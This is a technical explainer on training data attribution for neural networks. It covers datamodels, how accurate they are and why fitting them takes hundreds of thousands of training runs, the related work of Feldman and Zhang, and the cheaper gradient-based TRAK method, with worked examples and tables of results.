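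(There is a catch in the table. Every subset has two members, so adding 1 to all four scores and subtracting 2 from the constant would change none of the predictions. I.e. the data can't settle the overall level of the scores. Setting D's score to 0 settles it here. In a real dataset, where most images are presumably as irrelevant as the frog, the ℓ1 penalty makes much the same choice.)

### Accuracy on new random subsets

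Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a collection of satellite photographs labelled by land use. They trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on a version of FMoW with 21,404 training images in 62 classes.

On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, the correlation between predicted and true margins on new random subsets was above 0.99, where the true margin is the average over 100 networks trained on the same subset. This correlation pools all the test images, and easy images have higher margins than hard ones whichever subset the networks are trained on. The constant τ₀ can account for that difference without any attribution. But Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the subsets separately for three random images, and a strong linear relation between predicted and true margins held within each image.

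In their comparison of estimators, the correlation was much lower. Datamodels fitted to 100,000 networks had a Spearman correlation of 0.32 with the true margins, computed for each image and then averaged over the test set. The description doesn't mention averaging outputs, so the comparison was probably with single networks. If so, the two results are compatible. If a perfect predictor of the average margin had a correlation of 0.32 with single runs, then by the noise formula in the previous section its correlation with averages of 100 runs would be 0.96, treating the two kinds of correlation as interchangeable. Datamodels predict average margins very well, but the margin of a single network trained on a new subset is likely to differ a lot from the prediction.

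### Removing chosen images

Most people who use attribution want to know how removing particular training examples would change a prediction. A datamodel estimates the effect of removing a set R by summing the scores of the examples in R. This estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate, because the regression was fit only on subsets with half the data, while a training set with a few images removed is nearly complete.

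To test it, Ilyas and colleagues took 300 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from FMoW. For each, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, chosen in one of five ways:

- the highest datamodel scores
- the lowest datamodel scores
- the highest influence function estimates
- the highest scores from TracIn, the checkpoint method mentioned earlier
- the smallest distance from the query in a trained network's internal features

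Models were retrained 10 or 20 times on each reduced dataset, and their margins were averaged. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing the training data was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for FMoW.

These correlations combine removals that differ in size by up to a factor of 128, some chosen to lower the margin and others to raise it. A method that captured only the direction and rough scale of each effect would therefore produce fairly high correlations. Additional tests give more reason to trust the predictions. Removing up to 2,560 images with a score of exactly zero had a negligible effect, as predicted. When the removals reached 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the effects were more scattered but still correlated strongly with the predictions.

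### How few images hold up a prediction?

Ilyas and colleagues define the data support of a test image as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained networks misclassify it on average, meaning that the average margin falls below zero. An exact search would have to try every subset. Their search resembles the one Broderick and colleagues use for economic studies, with datamodel scores in place of influence estimates:

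1. Remove the k training images with the highest scores, for k = 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280.
2. Train 20 networks on each reduced dataset and average their margins on the test image.
3. Interpolate to find the k at which the average margin reaches zero.
4. Add 20 per cent to that k as a safety margin.

Models retrained without the interpolated number of images misclassified only 67 per cent of the 300 test images on average. Removing 20 per cent more training images raised the share to 92 per cent, so the safety margin was necessary. For that 92 per cent, retraining shows that the number removed is an upper bound on the data support, though a better search might find an even smaller set.

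The bounds are small. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images was enough to flip the prediction. For half of them, Ilyas and colleagues give two figures, "less than 200" in their introduction and "250 images or less" in their results. Both appear next to a share of 0.4 per cent, which corresponds to 200. The conference version also gives 200 but prints the share as 4 per cent, evidently a slip. Changing labels takes fewer images than removing them. For half of the test images, giving 35 chosen training images the wrong label was enough to flip the prediction.

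The same search worked much worse with other scores. With the best alternative, flipping the predictions for a fifth of the test images took more than 600 removals per image, and retraining confirmed only 60 per cent of the estimates. The influence functions in this comparison covered only the network's last layer, so we can't infer from this gap how EK-FAC or ASTRA would perform.

A shortcut that requires no retraining beyond the original pool is to add the scores from highest to lowest and count how many it takes to exceed the query's average margin. These counts correlated closely with the estimates from the full search.

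### Leakage and embeddings

The training images with the highest scores tend to look like the query and share its class, while those with the most negative scores tend to look like it but belong to another class. Datamodels can therefore help find test images that have near-copies in the training set, which inflate measured accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues showed crowdworkers each CIFAR-10 test image next to the training images that its datamodel ranked highest, and asked which ones pictured exactly the same object. For about 10 per cent of the test set, more than half of the workers picked the same training image. CIFAR-10 has no ground truth for near-copies, so this figure depends on the workers' judgement, and it excludes copies that the datamodels didn't rank highly.

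FMoW allows a stricter check because every image has geographic coordinates. When a test image was taken close to a training image, that training image was more often among the ten with the highest datamodel scores than among the ten nearest in a network's feature space.

The scores for one query also form a vector with one entry per training image. This vector can serve as an embedding, a numerical description of the query, and two queries have similar embeddings if the same training images matter to both. Clustering the embeddings within a CIFAR-10 class separated it into visually distinct groups. The embeddings also vary in more independent directions than ordinary network features. Ten directions captured at least 90 per cent of the variation in a trained network's features, while 500 captured only about half of the variation in datamodel embeddings. Some of that extra variation could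 be estimation noise, but at least some of it is real. When Ilyas and colleagues took several of the leading directions and removed the training images with the largest entries in each, margins fell on the test images most aligned with that direction and barely changed on the test set as a whole.

### What the subsampling fraction changes

For a typical photograph of a plane against a blue sky, if α is close to 1, every subset contains many similar planes, so every network classifies the photograph confidently and its margin hardly varies. The datamodel then gives each similar plane a score near zero, even if removing all of them would greatly reduce the margin. With a smaller α, some subsets lack most of these planes, the margin drops, and the regression divides that drop among their scores.

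The four training images show the same effect. Here are the scores for the duplicate planes A and B at each possible subset size, with the removals they predict:

| α | Score of A and of B | Predicted effect of removing A | Predicted effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining | – | 0 | 4 |

No value of α lets the datamodel predict both removals correctly. When α is 3/4, every subset contains at least one of the duplicates, so the regression has no data on what happens without them. No subset contains both when α is 1/4, so the regression attributes the whole effect to each.

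Suppose a large training set contains c interchangeable images, and the margin falls only if all of them are missing. If each random subset contains a fraction α of the training set, each image's score is the size of the fall times (1 − α)ᶜ⁻¹, the chance that the other c − 1 are absent. The c scores add up to the true group effect when c(1 − α)ᶜ⁻¹ = 1. Larger groups therefore need smaller subsets, with α at 0.5 for two images, about 0.23 for ten and about 0.05 for a hundred.

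Ilyas and colleagues also argue that a larger α works better when a prediction depends on only a handful of training images, as it may for an unusual photograph. When α is small, the regression spreads the variation over a large group of absent images and may fail to isolate the few that matter. They checked this in a simulation with a linear regression on 125 data points, where they removed all the points that shared some feature. Datamodels with a high α better predicted the effect of removing rare features, and those with a low α were better for common ones. On CIFAR-10, they show a test image whose near-duplicates get high scores at α = 0.1 but not at 0.5.

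Another drawback of a small α is that the datamodel describes noticeably worse networks than the ones people would use. ResNet-9 reaches 93 per cent accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 training set, 90 per cent on half of it (α = 0.5) and 72 per cent on a tenth (α = 0.1). For the removal experiments, Ilyas and colleagues report results at α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for FMoW.

### Why should a linear function work?

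Training a deep network is a long, non-linear process, and there is no obvious reason for its outcome to be a sum of separate contributions. Ilyas and colleagues say they have very little justification for assuming this beyond its success, and they leave open the question of why it works.

Saunshi and colleagues offer a partial answer. They split the output, as a function of the subset, into a constant, contributions from single examples, contributions from pairs, and so on. A linear datamodel can capture only the constant and the single-example part, so its error is the sum of everything else. They then bound that error using noise stability, which measures how similar the outputs are for two overlapping random subsets. To make the second subset, keep each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ and draw it afresh otherwise. If h is the average product of the two outputs divided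 by the average squared output, then

share of the squared output that a linear datamodel misses ≤ (1 − h) / (1 − ρ²)

Intuitively, networks trained on two large random subsets should behave alike on most queries, so h should be close to 1 and the error small. In an experiment with 1,000 test images, h was above 0.9 for about 44 per cent of them. Images near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero, had the lowest h and a worse linear fit.

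However, the theory gives a good reason to expect stable outputs, but a weaker one to expect that the remaining variation is linear. The bound is relative to the average squared output, which includes the square of the average. If the margin on some query averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared margin is 26, and a constant prediction of 5 misses only 1/26 of it, or 4 per cent. The bound would hold even if the scores of individual examples predicted nothing. Near the decision boundary, the average is close to zero, so the same amount of unexplained variation is a much larger share of the average squared margin.

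Later work has found some of the missing interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits non-linear datamodels to CIFAR-10 and identifies both redundant training images, such as near-duplicates, and images from different classes whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* replaces the linear sum with a sum of a few products. Each product has one factor per group of training data, so one group's contribution can depend on the others. The margin in the example with two planes, a bird and a frog is (4 − 2C) − 4(1 − A)(1 − B), so two such products express it exactly.

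How much this helps depends on the data. For a language model fine-tuned on facts, adding products to a linear datamodel raised the share of variance explained on unseen subsets from 0.579 to 0.668. On a reasoning task designed so that groups of data depend on one another, one version cut the prediction error by 89 per cent. Linear datamodels can therefore fail badly when the data has such dependencies, but the modest gain on facts suggests that they're often a reasonable approximation.

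### One dataset, one procedure, average behaviour

A datamodel has scores only for the examples in the pool it was fitted on. Because it doesn't use their content, it can't predict the effect of adding a new photograph, even one that closely resembles a photograph already in the pool.

A datamodel is also specific to a training procedure. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 removals with ResNet-18 in place of ResNet-9, keeping the other training settings the same. The datamodels fitted to ResNet-9 still predicted the effects of the removals, though less accurately. This may not hold for larger changes, such as a different optimiser or a pretrained starting point.

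A datamodel predicts how the average network behaves, so it can't explain why one deployed network misclassifies an image that another, trained on the same data, gets right.

Ilyas and colleagues have released the training subsets they drew and the margins they recorded, along with the scores of all ten classes for CIFAR-10, so anyone can fit a datamodel to another function of those scores without training a network. But changing the dataset or the training procedure requires a new pool of trained networks, which took 300,000 training runs for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5.

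## Why does fitting a datamodel take hundreds of thousands of training runs?

Fitting a datamodel takes so many training runs because a single training image usually changes a network's output far less than the random seed and the choice of other images do. Each run gives one noisy number per query, while the regression has to estimate a score for every training image. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but halving the error takes four times as many runs.

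### What the runs cost

Ilyas and colleagues trained these numbers of networks for their datamodels:

| α | CIFAR-10 runs | FMoW runs | Days on one A100 processor, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,500,000 | – | 59 |
| 0.2 | 750,000 | 375,000 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 59 |
| 0.75 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 177 |

Training a ResNet-9 on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on one A100. At that speed, 300,000 runs take 59 days, or about a week on a machine with eight A100s. The times for the other values of α are estimates that assume a run's duration is proportional to the size of its subset, since every network trained for 24 epochs. All four CIFAR-10 pools together would take one A100 almost a year. In the notes to their public data release, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) list another 10,000 networks per setting for evaluation, which brings the total number of networks for both datasets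 to just over four million.

Every CIFAR-10 pool has at least 150,000 networks trained on a given image and at least 150,000 trained without it. At α = 0.1, each image is in about 150,000 of the training subsets, and at α = 0.75, each image is missing from about 150,000. For FMoW, the minimum for each group is 75,000. Estimating an image's effect means comparing the networks trained with and without it, and the size of the smaller group limits the precision.

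The training time looks more reasonable per query. Ilyas and colleagues fitted 60,000 datamodels to the pool at α = 0.5, one for each training and test image, which averages to five runs, or about 85 seconds of training time, per datamodel. But because the queries share runs, the errors in their datamodels are correlated, as they are for the LDS.

Fitting the regressions also took a lot of computation. The matrix recording which images were in which subset has 15 billion entries for α = 0.5. Standard LASSO programs ran out of memory or didn't finish in a reasonable time, and an existing GPU solver took several hours per datamodel. At three hours each, 60,000 datamodels would have taken one GPU 20 years, far longer than training the networks. Ilyas and colleagues adapted the solver to fit the datamodels for the whole test set in one pass.

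### The noise in a single score

The simplest estimate of a training image's score is the query's average margin across the networks trained on that image minus its average margin across the networks trained without it. The query's margin varies from run to run with standard deviation σ, partly because of the other images in each subset and partly because of the seed.

With m runs on random halves of the data, about m/2 runs include the image and m/2 leave it out. The average of each group has variance σ²/(m/2) = 2σ²/m, so the difference between them has variance

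2σ²/m + 2σ²/m = 4σ²/m

and a standard error of 2σ/√m. For other subset sizes, the variance is σ²/(α(1 − α)m), which is smallest at α = 0.5 if σ stays the same.

To detect an effect of size d at three standard errors, we need d = 6σ/√m, or m = 36σ²/d². Here are the numbers for some invented effects with σ = 1:

| Effect of one image | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,600 |
| 0.03 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 360,000 |
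| 0.003 | 4,000,000 |

A threshold of three standard errors isn't strict when there are 50,000 images, because about 135 would pass it by chance even if none of them had any effect.

Real effects can't all be large, because they themselves contribute to σ. With half-subsets, an image whose presence adds τᵢ to the margin contributes τᵢ²/4 to the variance. Suppose that a perfect linear datamodel would explain a share q of the variance. Then the sum of τᵢ²/4 over all n images is qσ², and the typical (root-mean-square) effect is 2σ√(q/n). For 50,000 images, this is at most 0.009σ. Dividing it by the standard error gives

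typical effect / standard error = √(qm/n)

The number of runs has to grow in proportion to the number of training images to keep a typical score equally easy to distinguish from noise. With 300,000 runs and 50,000 images, the ratio of a typical score to its noise is at most 2.4, and it is well below that if the random seed accounts for much of the variance.

A fixed number of runs gives more precise scores if each run uses a new subset. Training several networks on the same subset averages out the variation caused by the random seed, but not the variation caused by the choice of the other images.

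### Removing one image at a time

Leaving out one image at a time would take far more runs than training on random subsets. In the invented case with σ = 1 and an effect of 0.01, detecting one image's effect at three standard errors would take about 90,000 runs without that image, even if the average on the full data were known exactly. Those runs provide almost no information about the other images, so measuring all 50,000 effects would take 4.5 billion runs. Networks trained on nearly complete data vary less, because only the seed changes, but even with a tenth of the variance, the total would be 450 million. When each run uses a random half of the data, it contributes to the score of every image, whether or not the image is in that half, so 360,000 runs are enough for all of them.

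Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this approach two years before datamodels. They wanted to know how much networks memorise, and defined an example's memorisation as the probability that a network labels it correctly after training on it, minus the probability after training without it. The influence of a training example on a test example is the same difference, measured on the test example. Their procedure is:

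1. Draw t random subsets, each with 70 per cent of the training set.
2. Train a network on each subset and record which training and test examples it gets right.
3. For each training example, compute the share of networks trained with it that get a given example right, and subtract the same share for networks trained without it.

The subset size of 70 per cent was a compromise. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the effect of removing an example from the full data, but leave fewer networks trained without that example.

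Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + ½e^(−pt/16)

where p is the fraction of examples included or the fraction left out, whichever is smaller. The number of training examples doesn't appear in this bound. With p = 0.3 and 4,000 runs, the bound is 0.0012, which corresponds to an error of about 0.035 in a probability. By contrast, they put the cost of the direct method at about n/s² runs for a standard error of s, or five million runs for 50,000 examples and s = 0.1.

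They used 4,000 runs each for handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. This was enough because they looked only for influences of at least 0.15. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs of training and test images with an influence that large. These pairs included 888 test images, 774 of which appeared in only one pair. When they repeated the search with two separate pools of 2,000 networks, about 82 per cent of the pairs in each result also appeared in the other. A few thousand runs can therefore find the strongest individual influences fairly reliably. Predicting a model's output for a new training subset is harder, because the output also depends on thousands of weak influences.

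Fewer training runs don't necessarily take less computation. At the speeds Feldman and Zhang report, a ResNet-50 took about four hours to train on CIFAR-100 using one P100, an older processor. Their 4,000 runs would have taken about 670 processor-days, over ten times as long as the 300,000 runs on CIFAR-10. They tried to save time by training a network once on the full data and retraining only its last layer on each subset, which was 720 times faster. But because most of the memorisation had happened in the layers they kept fixed, this method found only 38 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks.

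### From differences in means to regression

An unpenalised datamodel score is almost the same as a difference in means. In a regression on one image's presence alone, the slope is exactly the difference in means. Adding the other images changes little, because the subsets are random and so the presence of one image is nearly independent of the presence of another. Ilyas and colleagues prove that when each subset contains half the training set, the least-squares scores converge to Feldman and Zhang's estimates as the number of runs grows, up to a constant factor that depends on how presence and absence are coded.

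This makes it possible to work out how well unpenalised scores predict. A prediction for a new subset adds up n scores, each with an error of variance 4σ²/m. An error in one image's score affects the prediction according to whether that image is present, which multiplies its variance by ¼. The errors therefore add

n × 4σ²/m × ¼ = σ²n/m

to the expected squared error of the prediction. Even a perfect linear datamodel has an error of (1 − q)σ², so the total is (1 − q + n/m)σ². Always guessing the average margin has an error of σ². The datamodel beats this guess only if q is greater than n/m, which is one sixth for 300,000 runs on CIFAR-10.

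The same reasoning gives the expected correlation between the predictions and the outputs of single networks:

q / √(q + n/m)

When n/m is much larger than q, this is close to q√(m/n), so four times as many runs should roughly double the correlation. When Ilyas and colleagues used differences in means to predict whether a network would be correct, the correlation nearly doubled, from 0.028 with 25,000 runs to 0.053 with 100,000.

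For margins, differences in means from 100,000 runs had a correlation of 0.213. The formula gives that value if q is about 0.175, meaning that a perfect linear datamodel would explain roughly a sixth of the variance between single networks. (This is a rough estimate. It treats rank correlations as ordinary ones and assumes that q is the same for every image.) Most of the remaining variance probably comes from the seed, since datamodels predict the average of 100 networks so accurately. With q = 0.175, the expected errors are:

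| Runs | Error of unpenalised scores, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.83 |
| 50,000 | 1.83 |
| 100,000 | 1.33 |
| 300,000 | 0.99 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 0.83 |

By this estimate, 300,000 runs without a penalty would barely beat a constant guess.

### What sparsity buys

The extra error σ²n/m comes from adding up 50,000 noisy scores, most of which belong to images that have little effect on the prediction. LASSO sets most of these scores to zero, which removes their noise. This explains the earlier finding that 10,000 runs with the penalty gave better predictions than 300,000 without it. With 100,000 runs on margins, LASSO had a mean squared error of 1.38, compared with 2.05 for differences in means.

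According to Saunshi and colleagues, learning n scores to an accuracy of ε takes on the order of n/ε² training runs with ordinary regression in the worst case. If only S of the scores are nonzero, LASSO takes on the order of S log n/ε² runs. For 50,000 images, 500 of them with nonzero scores, S log n is about 5,400, so LASSO needs roughly one-ninth as many runs if the constants are similar.

Sparsity reduces the number of runs needed, but Ilyas and colleagues still trained 300,000 networks because a penalty high enough to remove noise also removes small real effects. Among 50,000 images with no effect, the largest estimate is typically a little over four standard errors from zero, so removing all of this noise would take a threshold of about 0.085σ with 10,000 runs and 0.016σ with 300,000. If q is 0.175, at most about 100 images can have effects above the higher threshold, and up to 2,700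 can have effects above the lower one. In practice, Ilyas and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the most accurate predictions on 50,000 held-out runs, which may let some noise through but keep more real effects. More runs still allow the datamodel to include more of the weak effects, which matter when someone uses the scores to remove a thousand images at once.

Ilyas and colleagues plot average prediction error against the number of training runs, along with a noise floor, the irreducible error due to the random seed. The error above that floor comes from errors in the estimated scores and from interactions that no linear function can express. More runs reduce only the errors in the scores. Earlier influence studies typically used fewer runs than there were training examples, and Ilyas and colleagues report that the curve flattened only with many more runs than that.

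### Measuring the misfit without fitting a datamodel

Before training 300,000 networks to fit a datamodel, a researcher may want to know whether a linear function will fit well. Saunshi and colleagues show how to find out with far fewer runs by using harmonic analysis, which splits a function into a sum of standard patterns, as a Fourier series splits a sound wave into pure tones.

Here the function gives the output of the model trained on each possible subset of the training data. Each training example is included independently with probability ½, and its code is +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent. The patterns are the constant 1 and all products of these codes. For two examples with codes a and b, they are 1, a, b and ab. Averaged over the random subsets, the square of each pattern is 1 and the product of two different patterns is 0. To find a pattern's coefficient, we can therefore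 multiply the output by the pattern for each subset and average the results.

Take the earlier case of four training images, where the margin is 4 if plane A or plane B is present, the bird C lowers it by 2, and the frog D does nothing. In terms of the codes,

margin = 2 + a + b − c − ab

Adding an image moves its code from −1 to +1, a change of 2, so the best linear score for each image is twice its coefficient. The scores are 2 for A and B, −2 for C and 0 for D, matching the regression. A linear datamodel can't express the term −ab, so its mean squared error is the square of that coefficient, 1. The margin's variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the linear datamodel explains three quarters of it. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for any inclusion probability, an example's score is a fixed multiple of its single-example coefficient,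 and the error is the sum of the squared coefficients for all patterns of two or more examples.

To estimate this error directly, train pairs of networks on overlapping subsets, with ρ setting the overlap as in the stability bound described earlier. Then multiply the two outputs and average over many pairs. The average product is

P(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients for all patterns of k examples. In the case with four images, P(ρ) = 4 + 3ρ + ρ². Suppose we measure 4 at ρ = 0, 4.31 at ρ = 0.1 and 4.64 at ρ = 0.2. A quadratic through these points gives B₀ = 4 and B₁ = 3. When ρ is 1, the two subsets are identical and the average product is 8. Subtracting B₀ and B₁ leaves 1, the error of the best linear datamodel, without fitting a single score.

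Saunshi and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations are enough to estimate this error to within ε, however many training examples there are. With ε = 0.1, 1/ε³ is 1,000, whereas n/ε² is five million for 50,000 examples. These figures leave out constant factors, which could be large. The proof also treats the output for each subset as a fixed number, which they suggest estimating by averaging 10 to 50 training runs. The method takes fewer runs because it estimates one overall error instead of 50,000 separate scores.

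They tried it on 1,000 test images. For almost half of them, the estimated error was below 10 per cent of the average squared margin. This percentage has the same weakness as their stability bound, since a large average margin alone can make it low. The estimates were also somewhat noisy. Estimates made with different values of ρ had a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the original ones.

### Is 300,000 a minimum?

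One estimator used 300,000 training runs on one dataset, and these papers don't show that this is the minimum. Saunshi and colleagues give upper bounds, which are numbers of runs that are enough, up to a constant factor. Feldman and Zhang's n/s² is the number of runs needed when examples are removed one at a time, and their subsampling estimator needs fewer.

Statistical theory shows that if the scores can take any values, no regression method that sees only the subsets and the noisy outputs can reduce the extra prediction error much below σ²n/m in the worst case. If only S of the scores are nonzero, the limit falls to roughly σ²S log(n/S)/m. These limits apply only to methods with no other information about the examples, so a method that also uses the images or the networks' gradients could need fewer runs. Ilyas and colleagues also suggest ways to make regression itself more efficient,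 such as choosing each new subset based on earlier results.

### The same approach for a small language model

*DsDm* uses datamodels to choose training data for language models, and the scale of its experiments shows how the compute required would grow. Its smaller models have 125 million parameters and train on 6 billion tokens. The candidate data is about 217 million sequences of 1,024 tokens each, from a large collection of web pages.

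Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb. One run therefore takes 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about ten hours on an A100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed. How many runs a datamodel would take is much less certain:

| Assumption | Runs | Years on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of runs as for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 | 300,000 | 340 |
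| Each sequence appears in 150,000 runs | 5.6 million | 6,300 |
| Six runs per sequence, as for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5 | 1.3 billion | 1.5 million |

The lowest estimate is probably too low. If a run trains on 6 billion tokens without repeating a sequence, it uses 2.7 per cent of the candidate data, so a given sequence would appear in only about 8,000 of 300,000 runs. Each sequence is also likely to have a smaller effect than one of 50,000 images. The highest estimate ignores any savings from sparsity. If as many sequences mattered to a query as images do for CIFAR-10, the logarithm in the LASSO rate would increase the number of runs by less than a factor of two, but there is no particular reason to expect the two numbers to match.

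Faster training lowers all three estimates in proportion. If a run took half an hour on one A100, 300,000 runs would take 17 years on one GPU, or about 6 days on a thousand. Researchers could still use the same runs for any number of queries if they saved either the trained models or each model's output on every query. The outputs take little space, but researchers would need the models for any query they hadn't planned for.

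Fitting a datamodel with hundreds of thousands of training runs was impractical for *DsDm*, whose candidate data has over 4,000 times as many examples as CIFAR-10. *DsDm* keeps the linear datamodel but estimates the scores with TRAK, which uses the gradients of trained models instead of the regression.

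## Can a datamodel be approximated with far fewer training runs?

Researchers can approximate a datamodel with tens of training runs instead of hundreds of thousands, though less accurately than the full regression. The regression needs so many runs because it uses only whether each example was present in a run. A trained network's gradients contain information about every example at once, and TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced, computes the scores from them. Training smaller models takes less compute per run, and scoring groups of examples leaves fewer scores to estimate. Both methods can be combined with TRAK.

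### How TRAK works

TRAK treats a trained network as a logistic regression, for which a good leave-one-out formula has existed since 1981. If the network gives an example's correct class the probability p, TRAK takes the output to be f = log(p / (1 − p)), which is close to the correct-class margin. The usual classification loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with output f. What remains is to make f linear in the parameters. The algorithm is:

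1. Train a network on a random subset of the data. Replace f on each example with its tangent at the trained parameters, f(θ) ≈ f(θ̂) + ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ(θ − θ̂). This turns the network into a logistic regression whose input for each example is the gradient ∇f(θ̂).
2. Compress each gradient to k numbers by random projection. Call the result xᵢ for training example i and x for the query, and let X be the matrix with rows xᵢ.
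3. Estimate each example's leave-one-out effect with the formula for logistic regression,
 xᵀ(XᵀRX)⁻¹xᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ),
 where R is a diagonal matrix with entries pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and hᵢ is the leverage. TRAK leaves out R and hᵢ.
4. Repeat with M networks, each trained on a different random subset, and average.
5. Optionally, move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest to zero, as the ℓ1 penalty does for datamodels.

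Before the optional last step, the score of training example i is

τᵢ = mean[xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ] × mean[1 − pᵢ]

where both means are over the M networks. The mean of 1 − pᵢ is large for examples that the networks fit badly, since those pull hardest on the parameters. The other mean compares the gradients of the query and the training example. The inverse matrix discounts directions that many training examples share, because no single example matters much there.

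For example, suppose k = 2 and XᵀX is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so the gradients are much larger overall in the first direction. Take a query with x = (1, 1) and two training examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with 1 − p = 0.5. Both examples have a plain inner product of 1 with the query, but TRAK gives them scores of 0.005 and 0.125.

Park and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, using 100 random halves of the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10:

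| Version | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.499 |
| With the leverage correction | 0.499 |
| With the leverage correction and R | 0.430 |
| Averaging the product instead of each factor | 0.416 |
| Without 1 − p | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

Removing the inverse matrix leaves little more than a gradient inner product, and almost all the accuracy disappears. The leverage correction makes no difference here, perhaps because it mostly rescales the scores without changing their order. Leaving out R helps, which is odd because the formula for logistic regression includes it, and the experiment doesn't show why.

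For a single network, TRAK is nearly an influence function. With the loss log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the gradient on a training example is −(1 − pᵢ)∇fᵢ, and the Gauss–Newton matrix is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)∇fⱼ∇fⱼᵀ over the training set. Substituting both into the influence formula gives a leave-one-out effect of

(1 − pᵢ) ∇fᵀ [Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)∇fⱼ∇fⱼᵀ]⁻¹ ∇fᵢ

If we set the weights pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) to 1 and project the gradients, this becomes TRAK's formula. The projection also replaces damping. As the projection dimension k increased, the LDS first rose and then fell. It rose because larger projections preserve inner products better. Park and colleagues suggest that a small k acts as regularisation. The best k was larger when they averaged over more networks.

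### Why it helps to average over networks

A single network's gradients depend on its random seed as well as its data. Averaging over several networks cancels some of the noise from the seed. On the cat and dog photographs, TRAK's LDS was 0.096 with one network, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100, though the projection size may have differed between the three experiments.

Training on random subsets also changes what the average estimates. On the full data, near-duplicates such as planes A and B in the earlier example have leave-one-out effects of zero, so even a perfect leave-one-out formula would miss their influence. A random half often contains only one of them, and removing it can then change the prediction. TRAK therefore approximates the average effect that a datamodel measures by applying its formula to networks trained on many subsets.

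Training on subsets may also help with memorised examples, which influence functions can miss. The factor 1 − p is close to zero for a network that has memorised an example, but Park and colleagues score every training example with every network, including networks that never trained on it. If 1 − p is 0.01 for the half of the networks that saw an example and 0.6 for the rest, the average is about 0.3, so the example can still get a high score. This might partly explain why averaging the two factors separately works better than averaging their product, although Park and colleagues give numerical stability as the main reason for averaging them separately.

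### How accurate is TRAK for the compute?

To compute the LDS, Park and colleagues trained five networks on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged their outputs. They compared TRAK with datamodels on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and QNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. For QNLI they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 examples. The times are for one A100 processor:

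| Dataset | Method | Networks | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| CIFAR-10 | Datamodel | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| ImageNet | Datamodel | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| QNLI | Datamodel | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |

TRAK was more accurate on all three datasets and took 125 to 275 times less computing time. Computing time fell by less than the number of networks did, because TRAK also has to compute a gradient for every example with every network. For QNLI, it used 2,000 times fewer networks but only 275 times less time, since each network took 64 minutes instead of 9.

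These datamodels were fitted with relatively few training runs. The one for CIFAR-10 used 5,000 networks, a sixtieth of the number that Ilyas and colleagues trained. Park and colleagues say that datamodels can outperform TRAK with enough runs. TRAK also improves with more networks, and with 100 it reaches 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI.

We estimated earlier that a perfect linear datamodel would explain about 17.5 per cent of the variance between single CIFAR-10 networks. If the rest comes from the random seed, averaging five networks per subset leaves a fifth of that noise, and the perfect datamodel would have an expected correlation of about 0.72. TRAK's 0.413 with 100 networks is a little over half of that. The 0.72 ceiling is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from TRAK and not from noise in the test.

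The older gradient methods did far worse in the same comparison. TracIn scored between 0.01 and 0.08 on these three datasets, and influence functions scored between 0.04 and 0.11. However, the influence functions covered only the last layer, because LiSSA diverged or ran out of memory with more layers. When Park and colleagues restricted TRAK to the last layer, its score fell from 0.413 to 0.120 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI. Much of TRAK's lead over influence functions therefore comes from using all the layers, as EK-FAC does.

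Taking several checkpoints from each run saves more training. With 100 networks from separate runs and k = 4,000, TRAK scored 0.355 on CIFAR-10. With 100 checkpoints from only five runs, it scored 0.329. Stopping the runs early also works to some extent. In a test with k = 1,000, the LDS was 0.308 after 25 epochs, 0.265 after 10 and 0.100 after one.

### Removing the examples that TRAK picks

Park and colleagues also tested TRAK by repeating the search for the smallest set of CIFAR-10 images whose removal flips a prediction. TRAK scores from 100 networks worked about as well as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks.

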